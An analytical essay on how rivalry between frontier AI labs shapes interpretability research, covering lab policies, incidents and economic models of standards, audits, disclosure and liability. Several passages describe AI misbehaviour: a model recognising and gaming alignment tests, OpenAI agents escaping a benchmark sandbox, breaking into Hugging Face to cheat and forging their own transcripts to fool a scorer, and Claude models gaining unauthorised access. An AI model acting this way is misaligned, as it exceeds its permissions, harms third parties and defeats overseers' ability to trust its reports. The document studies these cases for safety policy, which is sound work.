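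In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei urged companies including DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He added that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest more themselves. This is a plain statement of the quality-competition argument from the head of a frontier lab. He was also trying to influence competitors, so the essay is better evidence of what he hoped would happen than of what had happened.

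Critics object that the strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race. Mowshowitz reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed what this involves, including deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also quoted an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. He also wrote that a lab has far more influence over its rivals' standards when its models are among the best.

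Calvin's objection is strong because the benefit of Anthropic's example has to exceed the harm from a faster race. Nobody has estimated how much interpretability research Anthropic's example encouraged, or how much safety work its rivals gave up to keep pace with its models.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the protections the company would need as its models became more capable, and committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that such a commitment made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

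This is unusually direct evidence, since a senior executive named competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. It fits the crowding-out view well, but a company may also blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei later defended the change by saying the company needed flexibility. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for creating a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally, and Amodei defended that for the same reason.

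The promise covered safety in general, but it also created a financial reason to invest in interpretability. Suppose a month's pause would cost a lab $1 billion, and examining a model's internals has a 10% chance of producing the evidence that avoids the pause. The examination is then worth up to $100 million for that model. If the lab can decide to go ahead without the evidence, it no longer has this reason to pay for the examination.

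Version 3 created a different reason to invest in interpretability, because it also committed Anthropic to regular reports on the risks of its models. Interpretability can supply evidence for those reports, for example about whether a model has hidden objectives. But a report with weak evidence doesn't stop a release, so the reports are probably a much smaller incentive than the threat of a pause.

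Three months later Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, spoke at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He listed the pressure "to stay commercially viable and to stay at the research frontier", then geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He said these incentives will always influence people in the labs, however sincere they are, so the world needs informed critics outside the labs.

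Olah's remarks are credible because a founder has little to gain from admitting this about his own company. But he gave no example of a decision that these pressures had changed and did not say that they had reduced his team's budget. He also described some of the team's findings as "mysterious, even unsettling", including evidence of introspection and internal states that function somewhat like joy or fear. No customer seems likely to pay for that research, so competition had evidently not driven out all curiosity-led work by May 2026.

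### From full explanations to useful ones

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In their new approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability, a researcher starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and uses the simplest method that works, whether or not it involves a model's internals.

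The main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When the researchers subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This repaired a safety test that no longer measured what it was supposed to, although the team hadn't explained how the model worked.

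Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method. One copy of a language model is trained to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy has to reconstruct the activations from that description. The description scores better when it carries more of the original information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

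The method is quick to use because people can read its output, but the output may be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay against the new approach, objects that the model writing the descriptions can describe thoughts that weren't there, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

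More broadly, the essay complains that interpretability teams now have to beat cheaper methods on practical tasks, so work that produces understanding without improving a score may not survive. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their research by predicting its uses. Another commenter thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

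### Why the teams changed direction

Short-term work would probably increase under either the crowding-out view or the quality-competition view, so the increase does little to show which is right. It could also have happened without competition.

Disappointing results probably explain most of DeepMind's change. Nanda and colleagues had expected a classifier built from sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The features also worked poorly for making a model forget selected knowledge. The researchers had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. They now think they would have learned faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks from the start. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version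 of the field was probably dead, for technical and practical reasons.

Potts, a Stanford professor with no competitors to worry about, reached a similar judgement. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, and gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knows.

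Potts drew a different conclusion about long-term research. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on testing its behaviour, but he would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because the tests would eventually fail. He wanted more deep theory and thought the field should keep its ambitious goals. So weak results can explain why a team gave up on one method without explaining why it moved to shorter-term research.

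The speed of AI progress may explain the rest. Even for a monopolist, a five-year project is less attractive if very powerful AI may arrive in three. But competition speeds up progress, so it can shorten a team's planning horizon even if no manager asks the team to help the company compete.

By 2026 Anthropic's researchers had another reason for urgency. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Reading a model's activations becomes more valuable if labs can learn less from what it writes.

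This can't explain DeepMind's change, which was largely complete by the end of 2025, and it may itself be connected to competition. A model that needs fewer written steps answers faster and costs less to run, which helps a lab win customers. Competition on speed and price could therefore make written reasoning less informative and increase the need for interpretability, although no lab has said that it gave up readable reasoning to make its models faster or cheaper.

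Lindsey doesn't mention rivals among the team's reasons, and DeepMind attributed its change to the state of the science and the needs of AI safety. Researchers don't always know why managers fund them, and few would publicly cite commercial pressure. Still, DeepMind's weak results and the growing difficulty of monitoring at Anthropic are both well documented, while the argument that competition directly caused the changes rests on the theory that a racing lab cuts long-term work first.

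### Incidents as a source of demand

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to cheat on the benchmark. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent, which acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its instructions and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The incident gave OpenAI an obvious reason to improve oversight, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

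The break-in was less obviously a reason to invest in interpretability. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI said its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running. On that account, the cheapest remedy was to turn it on.

Henry thinks the investigation afterwards is a better argument for interpretability. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. An agent can't rewrite its activations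 by editing a file, so a probe would have been a useful check. But the word "interpretability" doesn't appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

The incident was expensive. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks. Epoch AI estimates the company's 2026 compute spending at roughly $50 billion. If a third of that goes to training, two weeks of training costs about $640 million, enough to fund a fifty-person interpretability team for more than ten years. OpenAI could have used the chips for other work during the pause, so the true loss was probably smaller, but even a modest chance of preventing another such pause would justify a large team.

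Interest in examining models' internals grew after the break-in. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, wrote in September that auditing models was becoming very hard and that labs would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) opens with the break-in and presents probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial reason to connect the break-in to its probes. Six weeks later, OpenAI described the probes in its own monitoring system but did not make clear whether it had added them because of the incident.

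Anthropic's evidence is stronger because Lindsey names incidents as a cause. On 30 July 2026 the company reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Lindsey, the interpretability team has since invested significantly in investigating this kind of behaviour, which often means working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The company also needed explanations it could give the public.

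The effects of incidents and competition are hard to separate here too. A lab in a hurry may leave a monitor off, which makes an incident more likely, and the incident increases demand for interpretability. In that case, competition would have raised interpretability spending by making the lab less careful. Nobody has shown that haste was why OpenAI's monitor wasn't running.

### How much the episodes can prove

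An event with several good explanations should only slightly change how likely we think the crowding-out view is. Superalignment's shortfall could have happened without rivalry squeezing safety research, because chips were scarce and the team's leader had fallen out with the chief executive. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a shortfall had a 60% chance of happening if rivalry does squeeze safety research and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Someone who started out thinking the crowding-out view was 50% likely should then think it 60% likely.

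Adding more episodes strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. Five independent episodes that each favoured crowding out by 3 to 2 would raise its probability from 50% to about 88%, but these episodes are far from independent because they involve the same few companies, the same chip shortage and the same rapid progress. They also support different conclusions, since Anthropic weakened a promise while OpenAI used probes in its monitoring.

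The choice of episodes is also biased. Outsiders know about Superalignment because its leaders resigned and people talked to reporters. A team that received its allotted chips every quarter would not have made the news, and neither would a little-known team that its lab quietly stopped supporting.

The episodes are better evidence against extreme claims. Frontier labs still work on interpretability after three years of closer rivalry, so competition has not driven it out. Google and OpenAI worked on it before Anthropic existed, so neither started because of Anthropic's example. A safety promise that required one company to stop alone did not last once its rivals were close, and Kaplan's explanation makes the effect of rivalry on that promise the best-supported causal claim in the record.

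A lab's internal records could settle much more. Suppose that OpenAI refused 40% of its safety researchers' requests for extra compute in the quarters before a strong release by a rival and 70% in the quarters after. That would look like rivalry crowding out safety work. But if the refusal rate for other researchers also rose by 30 percentage points, the release would have made chips scarcer for everyone, without affecting safety researchers more than others. If that rate rose by only 10 points, the remaining 20 would be a fair estimate of rivalry's additional effect on safety work. Labs that budget compute every quarter already have most of the numbers for this comparison, and they could publish the refusal rates without revealing what any project was about.

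## Rules that would change the incentive

Better records would show what rivalry does to interpretability research, but they wouldn't change what a lab gains from it. Roughly,

private gain = extra sales + losses avoided − cost of the research − cost of delay

where the losses include fines, lawsuits and damage to the lab's reputation. Governments can change any of these terms. The models below treat safety work as a single quantity or deal only with speed, so their implications for interpretability are inferences.

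### Minimum standards

A minimum standard adds a penalty for doing too little, so it raises the losses a lab avoids by investing. Tsoy adds two such standards to the supply-chain model in which one lab serves several competing firms. One requires the firms' products to reach a set level of safety. This makes the firms invest more if the level is higher than they already aim for, and changes nothing if it is lower. The lab doesn't invest less in either case.

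A standard for the lab can save money without making products safer. Suppose five firms each want the equivalent of 100 of their own safety examples. The lab's examples cost a twentieth as much, but 2,500 of them are worth only 50 of a firm's. Under Tsoy's formulas, a lab that splits the benefit equally with the firms gathers 625 examples, which are worth 25 of a firm's, and each firm adds 75 of its own. If a regulator makes the lab gather 2,500, each firm adds 50. The industry saves money, but the accident rate doesn't fall unless the regulator requires more than 10,000.

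Fines for accidents raise the amount of safety data that firms aim for. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, doubling those costs raises this target by 41%, as does halving the price of the data. All of this assumes perfect enforcement. A standard that is too strict can also drive a lab out of the market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less comfortable result. A lab brings a model to safety level *S*₀, and an application company then raises it to *S*. Safer products earn more, and the two share the revenue in proportions they agree beforehand. With an equal split and the simplest costs,

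lab's payoff = *S* / 2 − *S*₀²

company's payoff = *S* / 2 − (*S* − *S*₀)²

| Rule | Safety from the lab | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Lab must reach 0.5, company 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.49 standard makes the product slightly worse, even though the product was already safer than the standard requires. The standard guarantees that the company will do the work, so the lab stops investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect for any revenue split that gives both a share. The range of standards that backfire is wider when the lab keeps more of the revenue. Setting standards for both the lab and the company avoids the problem. Each can then rely on the other to invest, which in the table leaves both better off and gives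 companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue split is already fixed when the lab invests, so the lab earns nothing by reducing the company's cost of meeting the standard. In Tsoy's, the lab invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it receives part of what it saves the firms. A lab that can charge more for a safer model is closer to Tsoy's case, while one tied to a long contract is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

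For interpretability, the case for regulating the lab directly is stronger than either model suggests. A hospital that uses a closed model cannot access its activations, so it can meet a safety standard only by testing outputs, adding filters or choosing another model. A standard that applied only to hospitals would create demand for interpretability only if hospitals could get the lab to do the work.

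### Subsidies and the price of compute

In Tsoy's model, a research subsidy should go to whoever is doing the last part of the safety work. While the firms are still adding their own data, a subsidy to the lab mostly replaces what the firms would have spent, so only a subsidy to the firms makes products safer. Once the lab supplies everything, the subsidy should go to the lab.

Subsidising compute is riskier because a lab can use the same chips to make its model more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

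performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids a disaster, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a lab doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Among identical labs, more expensive compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only when θ exceeds α / β.

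Suppose α and β are both one half and a lab has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If the price of compute rises and the lab halves the compute it puts into each use, the risk falls to about 22% when θ is 1.5 but rises to about 28% when θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their newest models are harder to monitor, which suggests that θ is above zero but doesn't show whether it is high enough for more expensive compute to reduce the risk.

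A very large subsidy to one lab can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer keep up and the favoured lab can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy may intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues find that even helping the more cautious lab can raise the risk, since its rival may respond by cutting corners. Helping that lab reliably lowers the risk only if the rival is far too confident that safety is easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. They checked these claims by solving their model at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

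Labs could also divert interpretability subsidies if they came as chips or cloud credits. Funding for people, tools or outside researchers' access would be harder to divert, though a lab could still move its own staff to other work.

### Required safety shares

A rule could set the share of AI research spending that goes to safety. A 2024 article led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but no government appears to require a fixed share.

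Gan tests such a rule in the race model with three labs. The shares below are fractions of all compute, including compute used to serve customers. The 5% baseline is about 9% of research compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

| Required share for safety | Capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
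| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute lowers the risk by only about 21 percentage points, partly because safety research has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Five times the compute therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

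The labs also race harder, as they do when safety research becomes more productive. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to about 46% if they kept their old speed. A safety quota doesn't change the reward for arriving first. A speed rule for all labs, combined with the original 5% safety share, lowers the risk far more than a 25% share without the rule.

The 53.6% figure probably reflects too pessimistic a view of how labs would respond. At a 25% safety share, the racing labs in Gan's model put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, which they can do because the model omits customer revenue during the race. A real lab needs that revenue to pay its bills, so it would have less room to speed up.

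A compute quota would also encourage labs to choose interpretability methods for how much compute they use rather than how well they work. A lab short of its quota would have a reason to train more sparse autoencoders, which can use a lot of compute, even where a probe worked better. A rule that required results, such as finding faults that an independent body had planted in a model, would avoid this.

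Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The model has one regulated lab and represents its rivals as a deadline. Customers start with 45% of the compute and can have more once capability research ends. If their share would then exceed 63.5%, they lose less by giving up compute now than by waiting longer for capability research to finish, so the safety compute should come from their share. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research too.

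Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of their services over the period, or about two months' worth. Slowing capability research to free up the compute instead is a smaller sacrifice if that research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from capability research.

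### Checking how labs use their compute

Any rule about compute requires outsiders to know how labs use it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. It has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, for how long and on what data.
2. It sorts the jobs into capability research and other uses, and estimates how much compute is idle.
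3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, a lab starts with 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on other research. After a deliberate slowdown, these shares become 19% and 11%. In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to prepare stronger rules.

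The plan's cap on capability work would change which interpretability research a lab prefers. A project counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The cap would probably cover research into why a model cheats on coding tasks, but probably not a study of whether a model hides its objectives. Competition for customers favours the coding research, so the cap would partly offset that pressure.

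The random sample is less useful for checking interpretability. It picks projects in proportion to their compute, so a probe project using 0.5% of the non-capability compute would have about a 14% chance of appearing in a given disclosure. Dean and Larsen also warn that the basic version could not verify a slowdown if a lab tried hard to cheat, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

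Verified disclosure could help even without a cap, because a lab that has slowed down could prove it to rivals that would slow down only if others did. Dean and Larsen would start by adding the disclosures to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move them into financial reports, where false statements carry more serious liability.

### The White House Accord

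On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

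The companies set dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

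The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, has no penalties, and doesn't require the companies to publish the results. A lab can't lose customers over an audit that stays private, so the accord does little to raise the chance of exposure, which is what reputation depends on. An audit could still matter inside a lab if the board acts on the findings.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed and doesn't change what the lab gains by arriving first. A voluntary pledge on speed would probably fail too. If one of three labs cut capability research almost to nothing, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three.

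Each company also hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits, so it could profit from stricter requirements, but evidence from another industry supports the concern. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally choose and pay the firms that check their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The accord could copy this arrangement cheaply, although few firms yet know how to audit a frontier model.

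### Assessors inside the labs

Some outside evaluators now work much more closely with the labs. Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

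OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire's inclusion shows that at least one lab will let an outside company that specialises in interpretability help check its work.

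Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess. Competition could help keep those agreements in place, since a lab that expelled its assessors while its competitors kept theirs would appear to be hiding something. But competition could also lead labs to choose narrow scopes or friendly assessors. Publishing the agreed scopes would let customers and regulators compare them.

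### Whether audits create demand for interpretability

A lab will usually give an auditor the cheapest evidence of safety that the auditor will accept. Behavioural tests are often cheaper than research on a model's internals. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the accord's controls should monitor alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A lab could meet that aim with access logs and an AI system that reads its agents' transcripts.

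Interpretability becomes valuable when a model can recognise a test. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. In this example, behavioural tests catch 90% of misaligned models that can't tell they are being tested, but only 20% of those that can. A check of the model's internals catches 60% of the misaligned models that pass the tests, and neither method raises false alarms.

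| | Suspicion after the model passes behavioural tests | After it also passes the internal check |
|---|---|---|
| Model cannot recognise tests | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Model can recognise tests | 8.2% | 3.4% |

If the auditor had to be at least 95% sure that the model was safe, the lab would need the internal check only in the second case. If the rule only listed tests to run, the lab would never need the check. Audits are therefore more likely to create demand for interpretability if they specify how much assurance a lab must provide and if failing one can delay a release, but the accord includes neither provision.

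This demand would depend on whether the internal check worked. The 60% figure is invented, and nobody knows how often today's methods would catch a frontier model hiding its objectives. An auditor who trusted a poor method would create demand for false reassurance. Tests on models with planted faults would give a better estimate.

Auditors also need access to activations, which they can't get through an ordinary customer account. The labs could provide it on their own computers without releasing a model's weights. That would let specialists such as Goodfire spread the cost of their methods across several labs and might reduce the work each lab has to do. Total interpretability research could then grow even if the labs' own teams did not.

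### When a duty to disclose discourages looking

Requiring labs to publish the faults they find may help customers, but it could also reduce the labs' incentive to look for faults. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that mandatory disclosure can have this effect in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), using a model that covers products in general.

Suppose, for example, that customers would pay $100 million for a sound model and $50 million for a faulty one, and that 20% of models have a fault nobody can fix. Customers will then pay $90 million for a model the lab hasn't examined. If the lab examines the model and must disclose what it finds, it has an 80% chance of getting $100 million and a 20% chance of getting $50 million. The average is still $90 million, so the lab won't pay anything to look.

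If disclosure is voluntary, a lab can announce good news and keep quiet about bad news. Suppose half of all labs examine their models. Customers can't tell whether a silent lab found a fault or never looked, so they pay about $83 million for its model. Examining a model now gives a lab an 80% chance of earning $17 million more than it would by staying silent, an expected gain of about $13 million.

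Voluntary disclosure produces more research in this example, but customers whose models have faults never learn about them. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes better use of whatever firms know, because customers can act on the information. Which rule is better overall depends on how much less research firms do when they must disclose the results.

The result changes if the lab can repair the fault. If a repair costs $5 million, examining the model is worth $9 million under either rule, because a lab that finds a fault would rather fix it than keep quiet. A duty to disclose should therefore have little effect on routine debugging. It is more likely to discourage research into problems that labs don't know how to fix, such as a model that conceals its objectives, which are the problems interpretability researchers most want to find.

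One solution is to require labs to search for faults as well as disclose them. Regulators would have to define an adequate search, which is hard while the methods are changing quickly. Another solution is to let labs report some findings confidentially. NASA runs such a system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI version could pass warnings to other labs without naming the lab that found the fault, although customers would still not know which model had it.

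SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes, so the law may influence developers mainly by affecting their reputations.

### Liability

Liability makes a lab pay for harm to others, so finding a fault saves the lab more money. Under strict liability, a lab pays whether or not it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same result, because customers expect compensation for harm. News of a fault doesn't lower what they will pay, so the lab gains nothing by hiding it.

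One analysis finds that a negligence rule, under which a lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, has the same problem as no liability at all. Internal research may even count against the lab, because a document showing that it knew about a fault could help someone sue. Courts could reduce this risk by treating a serious interpretability programme as evidence of reasonable care, though that might reward impressive papers as much as useful work.

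Strict liability also has limits. If a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage and the lab could pay at most $100 billion, liability gives the lab reason to count only a fifth of the harm. Victims must also show which model hurt them, and this is hard when the harm is diffuse or delayed. Liability therefore gives the lab a stronger incentive to prevent an agent from deleting a customer's files than to study a danger that could bankrupt the lab.

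### Fewer labs

Another option is to reduce the number of competitors. In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same speed as labs under a common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the hazard included in the model. The chance of catastrophe would be about 6%, compared with 53% for two racing labs and 75% for three. Merging three labs into two would help, but most of the reduction in risk comes from removing the last rival.

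Consolidation would also make it easier to fund research that every lab can use. If a method cost $10 million to develop and was worth $6 million to each of five labs, none of them would fund it alone, but a company that owned all five would.

The case against a monopoly is also strong. A monopolist's customers and researchers cannot leave for a rival, which weakens two of the main reasons for a lab to invest in interpretability. Fewer teams would probably try fewer methods, and nobody could compare one lab's claims with another's. The monopolist would still ignore harm to the public, and merging American labs would not remove Chinese competitors. Sole control of the most capable AI would also give one company enormous power, a harm that none of these models includes.

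Competition authorities would probably object in any case. Based on August 2026 revenue shares, a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by about 1,300 points, to at least 2,750. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

### Joint research between rivals

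Labs could get some of the benefits of consolidation by sharing the cost of safety research while still competing for customers. Antitrust law doesn't forbid this. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research project against its harm to competition. Partners who notify the government owe actual damages rather than triple damages if they lose a lawsuit. European rules automatically exempt joint research by competitors only up to a combined market share of 25%, which OpenAI and Anthropic together would exceed by revenue. They could still cooperate, but they would have to justify the project on its own merits.

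A shared library of probes or a common test for hidden objectives should be fairly easy to defend under antitrust law. An agreement not to release models until everyone has run the test is riskier, because it limits when rivals can offer new products. Gan notes that the accord's plan for regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. The race model supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on price or output, but Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also use the meetings to coordinate prices.

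Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. That amount would pay for a fifty-person interpretability team for about two months, so antitrust law is probably not the only thing holding back joint research. Clearer guidance from regulators would show how much of the labs' reluctance comes from legal risk rather than competition.

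### Public funding

Governments can pay for research whose benefits no single lab can keep to itself. In the example of the $10 million method, a grant of just over $4 million would persuade one lab to develop something worth a total of $30 million to the five labs. The grant adds nothing if the lab would have done the work anyway, and the government can't easily tell whether it would have. Funding universities and nonprofits reduces this risk, since they have no product revenue to pay for the work.

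According to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes interpretability a research priority and calls for a programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute started an alignment research fund with £15 million, or about $20 million. The fund is small compared with a frontier lab's budget, but many interpretability methods can be developed cheaply on open-weight models.

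Public money is probably most useful for the long-term research that a lab under competitive pressure would cut first, and for testing whether published methods work. But outside researchers can't confirm that results from open-weight models hold for the most capable models unless the labs give them access. A government could make that access a condition of its contracts with the labs, which would cost far less than building its own frontier model.
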